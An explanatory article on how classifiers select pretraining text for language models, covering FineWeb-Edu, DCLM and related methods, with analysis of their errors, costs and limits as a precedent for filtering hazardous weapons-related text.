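# Quality classifiers for language-model training data as a precedent for filtering out hazardous text

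## What are quality classifiers and hazard filters?

Developers first train a large language model on a very large body of text, called the pretraining corpus. The model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Most of the text comes from the web, and developers discard most of what they collect. A quality classifier is a small model that helps them choose what to keep by scoring documents on how useful they are likely to be for training. A hazard filter is a procedure for finding text that conveys dangerous knowledge, for example about weapons, so that a model does not learn it. Hazard filters are newer, and developers build them with many of the same techniques.

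### The corpus and why developers cut it down

Most open pretraining corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that has been running since 2007. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports that by 2024 it had published 100 snapshots of the web, totaling petabytes of data. One snapshot holds about 3 billion pages, and *CCNet* (Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues, 2019) puts its plain text at 20 to 30 terabytes. Training sets have grown quickly. Meta trained its Llama 2 models on 1.8 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

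Raw web text makes poor training material. Pages contain menus, cookie notices and gibberish, and much of their text is duplicated. Wenzek and colleagues found that repeated paragraphs made up 70% of the text in a snapshot. Training on this sort of language can harm a model, and Penedo and colleagues suggest that this may be because people rarely use models to produce it. But a developer who filters too much runs out of text, because pretraining usually passes over the corpus only once or a few times.

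The oldest remedy is the heuristic filter, a hand-written rule that removes documents or lines. C4, an early web corpus, kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark. When Penedo and colleagues tried that rule on its own, it removed about 30% of all tokens, which they thought excessive. To find rules that removed less, they compared more than fifty statistics between a better and a worse version of the same old web snapshot. After testing, they kept three rules, which remove a document if no more than 12% of its lines end with punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together these rules removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. Their corpus, FineWeb, had 36 trillion tokens after a first round of basic rules, 20 trillion after deduplication, and 15 trillion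 when finished.

Rules like these check the form of a page. They can catch a list of keywords, but they pass a well-punctuated advertisement as easily as a clear lesson in chemistry. To separate those two, a developer needs a tool, such as a classifier, that responds to what the text is about and how well it explains its subject.

### From reference texts to model judgments

The first classifiers measured quality by similarity to texts that people already trusted. Wenzek and colleagues used Wikipedia. For each of 48 languages, they trained a simple language model on Wikipedia articles. The model predicts each token from the four before it. They then computed the perplexity of each web page, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. Pages with low perplexity resemble Wikipedia. They split the pages in each language into three equal parts by perplexity and trained word representations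 on each part. On a test of English word analogies, the representations trained on the most Wikipedia-like third were 77.9% accurate, compared with 74.2% for the middle third and 62.0% for the bottom third.

Even so, Wenzek and colleagues chose not to delete any text based on its score. The bottom third also contained valid text, such as blog comments in a spoken style and specialist forums full of jargon, and they thought some of it could be useful for specific applications.

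OpenAI was less cautious a year later. For GPT-3, as *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) explains, its researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that turns weighted word counts into a score between 0 and 1. Their positive examples came from Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. Their negative examples were unfiltered Common Crawl pages, which of course include some good ones. They then kept a page only if a random number, drawn from a Pareto distribution with its parameter α set to 9, exceeded 1 minus the page's score *s*. Worked out for the function they used, the chance of keeping a page is

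(2 − *s*)<sup>−9</sup>

so that a page with a score of 1 always stays, a page at 0.9 stays about 42% of the time, a page at 0.5 under 3% of the time, and a page at 0 once in 512. The random element was deliberate: it let in a few documents unlike the reference texts. The whole procedure cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) puts the share discarded at about 98.7% and calls the filtering extremely aggressive.

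*The Pile* (2021), an open corpus, used OpenAI's rule but set α to 3 to produce a dataset of the desired size. This kept 24% of its Common Crawl text, whereas an α of 9 would have kept 6%. It also replaced the logistic regression with fastText, a classifier light enough to run on ordinary processors. Perplexity scores remain in use too. *Rethinking KenLM* (2024) reports that a CCNet-style perplexity filter did better than fastText when both were trained on the same data.

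All of these filters need a body of text that already exemplifies what the developer wants. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft paper, avoided this need by using a large language model to rate the data. The team was training phi-1, a small model that writes Python code, and had over 35 million code files to choose from. They had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 of these for "educational value for a student whose goal is to learn basic coding concepts". A random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees, then learned to predict the rating from the file's embedding, a list of numbers that another model uses to represent the file.

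This filter substantially improved a 350-million-parameter model's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The model solved 12.19% of the problems after 96,000 training steps on unfiltered files, and 17.68% after only 36,000 steps on filtered files. This result comes from one small model and one benchmark, and "educational" is easier to define for code than for the web at large. The 50.6% score reported for phi-1 also depended heavily on textbooks and exercises generated with GPT-3.5, so it can't be credited to filtering alone.

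Meta applied the idea to web text for Llama 3. In its announcement, Meta (2024) described earlier Llama models as "surprisingly good at identifying high-quality data" and said that it had used Llama 2 to produce the training data for its quality classifiers. The team wrote down its quality requirements, had Llama 2 judge whether each sample document met them, and used DistilRoberta, a compact text model, to score the documents. It also tried an older kind of classifier, a fastText model that recognizes pages Wikipedia would cite. Penedo and colleagues (2024) noted that nobody had publicly explored the newer technique's effect on large-scale web filtering, and they built FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages, to test it.

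### The teacher and the student

The large model in this arrangement is the teacher and the small classifier is the student. The work is split between them because a large model can process a hundred thousand documents at a tolerable cost, but hardly a whole crawl. The scheme has four steps.

1. **Sample.** The developer draws documents from the corpus, usually a tiny part of it. For phi-1 it was fewer than 3 files in every 1,000.
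2. **Score.** The teacher reads each sampled document together with a written criterion and returns a verdict, which may be a yes or no, as with Llama 3, or a grade on a scale.
3. **Train.** The student learns to reproduce the teacher's verdicts from the text alone. The developer holds back some of the scored documents to check how often the two agree.
4. **Apply.** The student scores every document in the corpus, and the developer sets a threshold, the score at which a document stays or goes.

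The main advantage of a written criterion is that a developer who changes their mind about what counts as good text can rewrite the instructions and run the steps again, without finding a new reference collection. The weakness is that, from the second step on, the method treats the teacher's judgments as correct, and the check in the third step only measures how closely the student matches them. If the teacher applies the criterion wrongly, the error will spread to the whole corpus, and the measured agreement can still be high.

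The threshold also needs care, because the same score can mean different things from different teachers. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) compared scores based on three teachers at the same cut-off of 3. Scores based on Gemma-3-27B kept the most text, followed by Llama-3.3-70B and then Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, although all three ranked documents similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would be perfect agreement). A developer who changes the teacher therefore has to set the threshold again, even if the new teacher ranks documents in much the same order.

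### How to describe a classifier's errors

As a hypothetical example, suppose a classifier searches a sample of 1,000 documents for those that belong to some target class.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the target class | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Outside the target class | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of documents that belong to the target class, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of target documents that the classifier flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that belong to the class, 80 of 120, or 67%. The false-positive rate is the share of documents outside the class that the classifier wrongly flags, 40 of 900, or 4.4%. Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the 40 wrongly flagged documents, but precision is a share of all flagged documents,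 while the false-positive rate is a share of all documents outside the class. A classifier can therefore have a low false-positive rate and poor precision. If recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, precision falls as the class becomes rarer.

F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which comes to 73% in the example. Plain accuracy, the share of all documents on which the classifier is right, is 94%. That sounds far better, but a classifier that flagged nothing at all would score 90%.

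*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) describes a reconstruction of GPT-3's filter that reached an F1 of 90.4% and an accuracy of 91.7% on held-out text. The test set held about 33,000 documents from the reference collections and 72,000 from Common Crawl, a prevalence of roughly 31%. The developers chose that mixture, and the open web may have a different one. The labels recorded where each document came from, so the high F1 shows that the filter can tell Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages from the general crawl, but doesn't establish that it can identify high-quality text.

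### Text to keep and text to remove

The target class of a hazard filter is text that would teach a model something its developer does not want it to learn. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier at Anthropic to find harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the remaining text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which studies the same approach for biological threats, sets two conditions for success: the filtered model should know much less about the target subject than an unfiltered one, and about as much about everything else. Developers filter before training because later remedies are weak. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that once a base model has a capability, it is extremely hard to remove.

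Developers have long removed other unwanted material, and the word "safety" is used for both this and hazard filtering. For Llama 3, Meta dropped websites with adult content or large amounts of personal data, along with domains it ranked as harmful under its own standards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes filtering adult content and personal data, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work. Blocking websites is a reasonable way to remove pornography, but it is much less effective against dangerous technical knowledge, which may appear in a few paragraphs of a respectable journal or textbook. Unwanted text often appears inside otherwise harmless documents, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* points out, so removing whole documents also removes good text.

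A quality filter selects text to keep because it is useful for training, while a hazard filter selects text to remove because of what it would teach the model. The errors in the table therefore have different consequences in the two cases. If the 100 target documents are good educational pages, the 20 misses are a small loss that the rest of the web can make up, and the 40 false alarms are mediocre pages that slightly dilute the corpus. If the 100 are hazardous, the 20 misses go into training, and catching the other 80 does not offset them. The 40 false alarms are harmless pages, perhaps good biology, that the model will never see. The two aims can also conflict over a single page, because a clear explanation of a dangerous technique might well score high for educational value.

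The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts data filtering as an effective measure against some unwanted capabilities, but lists high cost, filtering errors and damage to dataset quality among its difficulties. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies getting good labels at scale as the critical challenge. Quality filtering had the same problem earlier. One solution was the teacher-student scheme, and another was to choose the examples of good text more carefully. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) used the second approach in *DataComp-LM*. Their finished dataset keeps 3.8 trillion tokens from a pool of 240 trillion, or about 1.6%.

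## How did FineWeb-Edu extend one model's scores to 15 trillion tokens?

Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, built FineWeb-Edu by running the four steps of the teacher-student scheme over the finished FineWeb corpus. They released the prompt, the teacher's scores and the trained student along with the filtered text, so other developers could copy the whole procedure, whereas Meta had kept its Llama 3 classifiers private.

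### The teacher's instructions

The Hugging Face team drew 460,000 random pages from a single Common Crawl snapshot of early 2024. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), scored each page from 0 to 5 for educational value. According to the team's web report, *FineWeb*, they also tried scoring pages with two Mixtral models and combining the scores of all three models, but Llama 3 alone gave the most reliable results.

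The prompt uses an additive scale. A page starts at zero and earns one point for each of these conditions:

1. It gives some basic information on an educational topic, even if advertising surrounds it.
2. It covers matter relevant to education, though perhaps superficially or in a disorganized way.
3. It is coherent, suits educational use and introduces key concepts from school curricula.
4. It resembles a textbook chapter or tutorial for grade school at most, with clear writing and little irrelevant material.
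5. It is outstanding for teaching at primary or grade school, with detailed reasoning and nothing complex or off the subject.

The teacher then justifies the total score in up to 100 words and ends with that score in a fixed format that a program can extract.

Penedo and colleagues compared several prompt formats, including a single rating that places the page in one of several predefined categories. The additive scale worked best. They explain that it lets the model consider each criterion in turn as it builds the score. Asking for the justification first may also help, because the model's stated reasons can then influence the score it writes.

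The team aimed at school-level knowledge so that the teacher model would not favor highly technical pages, such as the abstracts of research papers. A page with concepts too complex for grade school can meet the third condition but not the fourth or fifth, so even an excellent advanced page should score no higher than 3. A score of 5 means that a page is ideal for teaching children, which is narrower than being ideal for training a model. With a threshold of 3, the team could keep some advanced pages.

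### The student

The student has two parts. The first is Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, an existing model that turns a page into an embedding. The second is a linear regression, which predicts the teacher's score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding:

score = *b* + *w*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*e*<sub>n</sub>

Here the *e* values are the embedding, and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The team trained on 410,000 of the scored pages, going through them 20 times, and held back the other 50,000. They kept the encoder, which produces the embedding, fixed during training. Training therefore takes little compute, but the student can only draw distinctions that the embedding already captures.

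A regression can return a score such as 2.7, so the team rounded each result to a whole number from 0 to 5. A page therefore passes the threshold of 3 if its raw score is above 2.5.

The encoder also reads at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 English words. When a user named divonysus asked about longer pages in *Documents in fineweb dataset may exceed max context length of this classifier*, a member of the Hugging Face team replied that the code truncates them to the model's limit. The student therefore scores only the opening of a long page, and this affects a good deal of text. *TBDFiltering* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) reports 5.85 billion pages and 4.13 trillion tokens in FineWeb after the removal of repeated web addresses, an average of about 700 tokens a page. For an educational filter this probably matters little, since the first few hundred words usually show what kind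 of page it is. A hazard filter with the same limit would miss any dangerous passage further down.

### What the F1 of 82% measures

Penedo and colleagues report that the classifier reached an F1 of 82% on the held-out pages at a threshold of 3. They used Llama 3's scores as the ground truth, so the figure measures only how well the classifier reproduces those scores.

The figure is also higher than the ordinary F1 for educational pages. The documentation for the student, Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier*, gives counts of how the two models scored 46,867 held-out pages. The table below splits those counts at the threshold.

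| | Student: 3 or more | Student: below 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher: 3 or more | 2,679 | 1,660 | 4,339 |
| Teacher: below 3 | 834 | 41,694 | 42,528 |
| Total | 3,513 | 43,354 | 46,867 |

By the teacher's scores, 9.3% of pages are educational, meaning they score 3 or higher. The student identifies these pages with 76% precision and 62% recall, for an F1 of 68%. Its F1 for pages scoring below 3 is 97%. The two F1s average about 83%, so the published 82% is probably an average over both classes, raised by the larger class, which is easier to classify.

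On these counts, the student missed 38% of the pages that the teacher would have kept. Most of the misses were close, since the student gave a 2 to 1,589 of the 1,660 pages. Over the whole set, 99% of its scores were within one point of the teacher's. It did worst at the top of the scale, where it had the fewest examples to learn from. Of the 125 pages that the teacher gave a 5, the student gave a 5 to only one.

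Hugging Face attributes most of the disagreement to noise in the teacher's scores. It also warns that the student may do less well on specialized or university-level text and may overfit to academic-looking pages at high scores. Such overfitting would partly restore the preference that the prompt was meant to prevent.

### The threshold and the results

To set the threshold, the team trained small models on text filtered at different scores. A threshold of 3 gave the best average result. Higher thresholds improved results on tests of knowledge and reasoning but significantly lowered them on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and PIQA, which tests practical knowledge of physical objects. A threshold of 3 kept 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%. A threshold of 2 also performed well, so Hugging Face used it for a second version with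 5.4 trillion tokens, for developers who need more text.

For the main comparison, the team trained a model with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each corpus.

| Benchmark | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions on many subjects | 33% | 37% |
| ARC, school science questions | 46% | 57% |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. The gain, from 8 points above chance to 12, is therefore larger than it looks from the raw scores. Models also learned faster from the filtered text. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while one trained on Matrix, the next-best open corpus on this test, took about 300 billion.

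The average score across all the benchmarks rose by only about 2%, and the HellaSwag score fell slightly. The largest reported gain was on ARC, which matches the filter's criterion most closely because its questions are at the level the prompt was written for.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues later tested the released student by training Gemma 3 models of 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens each, drawn from three web corpora. Compared with unfiltered text, the student's selection raised ARC scores by 11% in relative terms, but MMLU scores fell by 0.6%, and scores on most other tests barely changed. Busa-Fekete and colleagues say this does not contradict the original result, since the models and the amount of training differ. The ARC gain has now appeared in two quite different setups, but the MMLU gain seems to depend more on the setup.

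### The cost of scoring every page

Running the student over all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours on H100 chips, the Nvidia processors that many developers used for training at the time. Nobody ran the teacher over the same text, but simple arithmetic gives an idea of the cost. A language model needs about 2 operations per parameter for each token it reads, so the total would be

2 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

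At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak rate, this would take 5.25 billion seconds, or roughly 1.5 million H100 hours. The student took about 1/240 of that time. The estimate for the teacher is low because it leaves out the instructions the teacher would have to process with every page and the justifications it would have to generate.

Scoring the 460,000 pages with the teacher took much less compute. If each call involved 2,000 tokens, the same arithmetic gives about 90 hours. The real figure was probably higher, because writing text is slower than reading it, but it would still be small next to the student's 6,000 hours.

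The student saves computing time because it is much smaller than the teacher. The weight file in Hugging Face's *fineweb-edu-classifier* repository is 438 megabytes, which at 4 bytes per parameter means about 110 million parameters. The teacher has about 640 times as many. Computing time falls by a smaller factor, perhaps because such a small model does not keep a large chip fully occupied.

These figures suggest that a developer building a hazard filter could use far more teacher labels than FineWeb-Edu did. If the estimate is roughly right, generating ten times as many would still take less compute than running the student over the corpus once.

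### Other languages

Developers working in other languages have since repeated the method, usually with a new teacher model. For a German model with 2.7 billion parameters, Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Device*, had Mistral-Small-24B score 1.4 million pages from 0 to 5, and trained a linear regression on the same kind of embedding that FineWeb-Edu used. They then trained test models on 20 billion tokens at each of several thresholds. Models trained on text scoring 1 or above did no better than models trained on text without the educational filter. A threshold of 2 gave measurably better results, and 3 brought no further gain, so they chose 2 because it keeps more text.

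In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025) chose a teacher for the Romanian version by testing a wide range of models and prompts on 100 reference texts. They had scored only 50 of these texts by hand. The other 50 were translated FineWeb-Edu pages, which kept the scores that the English student had given them. Gemma-3-12B, prompted in Romanian to reason step by step, did well for its size, and the researchers used it to label over a million pages.

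Their student model predicts a page's topic, format and reading level as well as its educational value. With a threshold of 3.5, it selected 6.4 billion tokens. That was too little text to train a model from scratch, so the researchers used it to continue training Llama-2-7B. The resulting model scored higher on Romanian translations of MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag than Llama-2-7B trained further on unfiltered text.

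The English, German and Romanian teams used thresholds of 3, 2 and 3.5 on nominally the same scale, though their teacher models, corpora and needs all differed.

FineWeb2-HQ, a filtered corpus in 20 languages that is often listed with these projects, labels its training examples by their source rather than by a teacher model's scores. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* that its developers took positive examples from curated collections of questions, answers and instructions, and negative examples from random web pages. The developers then trained a small neural network to tell the two apart from their embeddings. This approach is closer to that of *DataComp-LM*, although the frozen encoder resembles FineWeb-Edu's. Models trained on the best 15% of tokens matched models trained on the full corpus.

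Turki and colleagues also tested whether such a classifier works in a language it has not seen, by training one on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and applying it to French pages. Its ranking correlated at 0.88 with that of a classifier trained on French. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on its selection did slightly better on average than one trained on the French classifier's selection. Turki and colleagues can't say whether the classifier recognizes good content or only formatting that the curated examples share across languages.

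*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues, 2026) used FineWeb-Edu's student model as a teacher for languages with few good examples. Qwen3-32B translated a 0.1% sample of the web text in 100 languages into English, which produced about 5 million documents and took about 750 H100 hours. The student model scored the translations, and a new network learned to predict those scores from embeddings of the original pages.

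In tests with models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the new classifier performed about as well as earlier multilingual filters. Even a version trained only on English pages clearly beat unfiltered text. The researchers also note that frozen encoders let developers reuse the embeddings for other tasks. A developer who stores a corpus's embeddings could in principle score it for a second criterion without running the encoder again.

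### From language model to BERT to fastText

Even a student of 110 million parameters can be too slow for a team with little hardware. In *MoganBert-TR*, the Turkish developers Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026) wanted to use fastText, the light classifier that *The Pile* had used. They had a language model score about 6,000 pages from 0 to 5 and trained fastText on the scores, but it was only about 54% accurate. A Turkish version of BERT, a larger text model, trained on the same labels, gave the exact score for 70.7% of pages and came within one point for 93.9%. But it processed only 96.5 documents a second, so a billion documents would take 120 days.

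The team trained a new fastText model on about 480,000 decisions that BERT had made to keep or discard a page. On a batch of pages BERT had not seen, the two models agreed 94.4% of the time. FastText handled about 8,880 documents a second, roughly 90 times as many as BERT, so a billion documents would take about 31 hours.

Yılmaz and colleagues describe this as a speed-up with no loss of accuracy, but their test can't support that claim, because the 94.4% measures agreement with BERT, which itself often differed from the language model. The rise from 54% to 94.4% also doesn't mean that fastText became that much better at the same task, since the second version had 80 times as many labels and an easier question, with two possible answers instead of six. The useful finding is that a mid-sized model can turn a few thousand expensive labels into hundreds of thousands of cheap ones, though the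 new labels include its errors.

### Spending teacher calls where they are needed

Busa-Fekete and colleagues, a group at Google, removed the trained student altogether. Their method, TBDFiltering, embeds all the text and groups similar passages into a tree of clusters, with large groups at the top and smaller ones below. It then works down the tree:

1. The teacher scores 100 random passages from a cluster, and the program averages the scores on a scale from 0 to 1.
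2. If the average is above an upper limit, the whole cluster stays. If it is below a lower limit, the whole cluster goes.
3. If the average falls between the limits, the program moves on to the smaller clusters inside and repeats the test.

Teacher calls therefore go mainly to parts of the corpus where good and bad text are mixed. The researchers prove a bound on the errors. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the average quality of all discarded text is no higher than

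*α* + √(ln(1.3*K*/*δ*) / *N*)

where *α* is the lower limit, *N* the number of passages scored per cluster, and *K* the number of clusters in the final division. The bound is loose at realistic settings. With *N* = 100, *K* = 1,000 and *δ* = 0.05, the second term is 0.32, nearly a third of the scale. In their experiments, the researchers used a less conservative statistical estimate instead.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the teacher, the method scored less than 10% of the passages. But FineWeb has about 6 billion passages, so scoring even 1% of them would take 60 million calls to the teacher, compared with FineWeb-Edu's 460,000. Models trained on the selected text did 1% to 5% better than models trained on unfiltered text. With FineWeb-Edu's own prompt, the method beat the released student at the two smaller model sizes and tied with it at the largest. Busa-Fekete and colleagues call this comparison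 inconclusive because the two methods used different teachers.

The method assumes that similar passages should be treated the same way, which is reasonable for educational value but risky for hazards. If one passage in 1,000 in a cluster is dangerous, a sample of 100 will contain no dangerous passages about 90% of the time. Even if the sample included one, it would hardly change the average, so the whole cluster would stay in the corpus.

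At least one published classifier uses FineWeb-Edu's recipe to identify pages by subject. *Finance Document Classifier* decides whether a page is about finance, using the same encoder with a regression trained on 110,000 web pages that Qwen2.5-72B had scored from 0 to 5. Switching to finance required a new question for Qwen2.5-72B and new labels, but the architecture stayed the same.

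## What does DCLM's filter learn from its examples of good text?

Li and colleagues trained the DCLM filter, described in *DataComp-LM*, on 200,000 texts they had chosen as good and 200,000 random web pages, without using a teacher model. The filter only had to tell the two groups apart, so it treats whatever separates them as quality.

### How fastText scores a page

The classifier is fastText, the light model that had already replaced logistic regression in *The Pile*. In *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016), Joulin, Grave and colleagues at Facebook proposed it as a simple, fast baseline. It handles a page in four steps:

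1. It lists the words on the page and, if the developer chooses, the pairs of neighboring words.
2. It looks up a vector, a short list of numbers, for each word and pair.
3. It averages these into a single vector for the page.
4. A linear classifier turns the average into a probability for each class.

Training adjusts the vectors and the classifier's weights together. There are too many possible word pairs to store a vector for each, so a fixed rule sorts the pairs into 10 million slots, and all the pairs in a slot share a vector.

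As *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) points out, the averaging and the classifying are both linear. With two classes, this means that the whole calculation reduces to one fixed weight for each word or pair:

*z* = (*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>) / *n*

P(good) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>)

Here *n* is the number of words and pairs on the page. A word counts the same wherever it appears, and word order matters only within pairs of neighboring words.

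Unlike FineWeb-Edu's student, fastText can process the whole of a long page, but because it averages over the words, a short passage has little effect on the page's score. Suppose the words in a target passage have an average weight of 4 and those in ordinary text average −1. The passage scores 0.98 on its own, but in an otherwise ordinary page 20 times as long, *z* falls to −0.75 and the score to 0.32. This does little harm in a quality filter, but a hazard filter would let the passage through unless the developer scored long pages in pieces.

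fastText's simplicity makes it fast. Joulin and colleagues trained it on more than a billion words in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) notes that it needs no graphics chips, even for a corpus the size of FineWeb. On standard tests such as judging whether a review is positive, it was about as accurate as the neural networks of the time, but Joulin and colleagues weren't sure that such simple tasks were the right way to compare it with deeper models.

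### The good examples and the random pages

Of the good examples, 100,000 came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and responses, much of it written by language models. The rest came from r/ExplainLikeImFive (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Li and colleagues paired each question with its highest-scoring answer and kept the pair only if the question's score was not negative, the answer scored at least 5, and the question had at least three comments. Language models therefore influenced this filter through the examples they generated, not by scoring web pages.

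The random pages came from a corpus already cleaned by heuristic filters and deduplication, so training did not focus on detecting gibberish. The team also tried to remove accidental differences between the good text and the random pages. When they tested Wikipedia as the source of good text, they deleted the headings "See Also" and "References", because at least one of them appears in 90% of articles and the classifier could have relied on it. Yılmaz and colleagues had a related problem with their first Turkish fastText filter, which discarded legitimate short texts along with the junk.

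Even without such accidents, the score has a particular meaning. With equal numbers of good and random examples, a perfectly trained classifier would give a text *x* the score

*s*(*x*) = *p*<sub>good</sub>(*x*) / (*p*<sub>good</sub>(*x*) + *p*<sub>web</sub>(*x*))

where the two *p* values are the probabilities of finding such a text among the good examples and among the random pages. A kind of text that is equally common in both groups scores 0.5, however well written it is. The highest scores go to text that is common among the good examples and rare on the web. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports this effect in filters of the same design: they favor those good examples that lie farthest from the web pages. DCLM's filter therefore selects pages that are distinctively like a helpful answer to a question, which is narrower than selecting good pages.

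### How the filter compared with others

Li and colleagues tested several filters by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the text each one selected. Their main measure is CORE, an average over 22 benchmarks, rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

| Filter | Basis for the score | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | Resemblance to OpenHermes and ELI5 | 30.2 |
| Perplexity | How well a small language model predicts the page | 29.0 |
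| AskLLM | A language model's opinion of the page | 28.6 |
| No model filter | Heuristic rules and deduplication only | 27.5 |
| BGE classifier | A linear classifier on embeddings from BGE, an existing encoder | 27.2 |

AskLLM's result is the surprising one because no other method in the table has an instruction-following model read and judge each page. Mistral-7B-Instruct read up to 1,024 tokens of each page, and AskLLM used the model's probability of answering "yes" as the score. But a single yes-or-no question covered structure, useful facts, help with tasks such as writing letters, and freedom from harmful content. FineWeb-Edu's teacher model had ten times as many parameters and answered a much narrower question. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this version of prompting than against teacher labels in general.

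The BGE classifier has much the same structure as FineWeb-Edu's student, yet it did 0.3 points worse than no model filter. The difference may be noise, because Li and colleagues could not sufficiently explore how much results vary between training runs. The filters also differ in more than the type of classifier. For example, the perplexity filter used a language model trained on Wikipedia, books and research papers, so its examples of good text were different too.

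A second set of tests is more informative because they all used fastText and differed only in the good examples or the share of pages kept. The models in these tests each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 138 billion tokens.

| Good examples | Share of pages kept | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2% |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2% |
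| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| OpenWebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0% |

Changing the examples of good text moved the CORE score by 6.3 points, and changing the threshold moved it by 2.3. The only change the team tried to fastText itself was adding word pairs to single words, which moved CORE by 1.0 point and slightly lowered the average over all 53 of their benchmarks. The MMLU scores are less useful because most of these models scored close to chance.

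In another comparison with the same training settings, a model trained without the fastText filter reached a CORE of 38.3. All three older reference sets scored lower, including the mixture modeled on GPT-3's. Using the filter with badly chosen examples was therefore worse than leaving it out, even though Wikipedia and books are respectable sources. Li and colleagues kept the strictest setting for their final corpus. A model of the same size trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from that corpus with some code and mathematics added, scored 64% on MMLU.

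Many benchmarks and DCLM's good examples both consist of questions and answers, and this shared format may explain part of the gain. Copied test questions probably didn't contribute, because the MMLU score rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%, when the team removed the MMLU questions they could find in the corpus.

The choice also puts text that looks nothing like an answer at a disadvantage. In *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens of web text. They measured performance on code in bits per byte, the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, where lower is better. Random pages gave 2.73, DCLM's filter 2.67, and a method that selects for variety 2.56. DCLM's filter therefore improved on random selection, but by much less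 than the variety method did. On seven general benchmarks, DCLM's filter came first. Ma and colleagues conclude that it keeps too little code-related text. Adding a separate code dataset narrowed the gap between the filter and the variety method but didn't close it.

### Do the examples matter more than the classifier?

DCLM's results suggest that a developer should put more effort into choosing the examples than into building a more sophisticated classifier. Later work supports one part of this claim better than the other.

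*Predictive Data Selection* (Shum, Huang et al., 2025) also trained fastText on about 200,000 good and 200,000 bad examples, but chose both groups from the web by a different rule. It took six Llama models with known benchmark scores and measured how well each one predicted a page. A page's score is the share of the 15 possible pairs of models in which the model with the better benchmark results also predicts the page better. The highest-scoring pages became the good examples and the lowest-scoring ones the bad. At about 1 billion parameters, models trained on the resulting selection beat those trained on DCLM's by about 2 percentage points on average. Both methods used the same kind of classifier and the same pool of text, so the examples account for most of the difference. Using benchmark results to find the examples may give the method an advantage on benchmarks.

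There is less evidence about how much the choice of classifier matters. *Fasttext vs BERT*, an informal online report, describes an experiment in which both classifiers were trained on the same examples, with MMLU questions as the good text and pages from DCLM's pool as the bad. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters did better when trained on the text selected by BERT, the stronger classifier, by about 0.015 bits per byte on Paloma, a varied collection of test text. That is a small gain on a single kind of measure, and exam questions are an unusual choice of good text.

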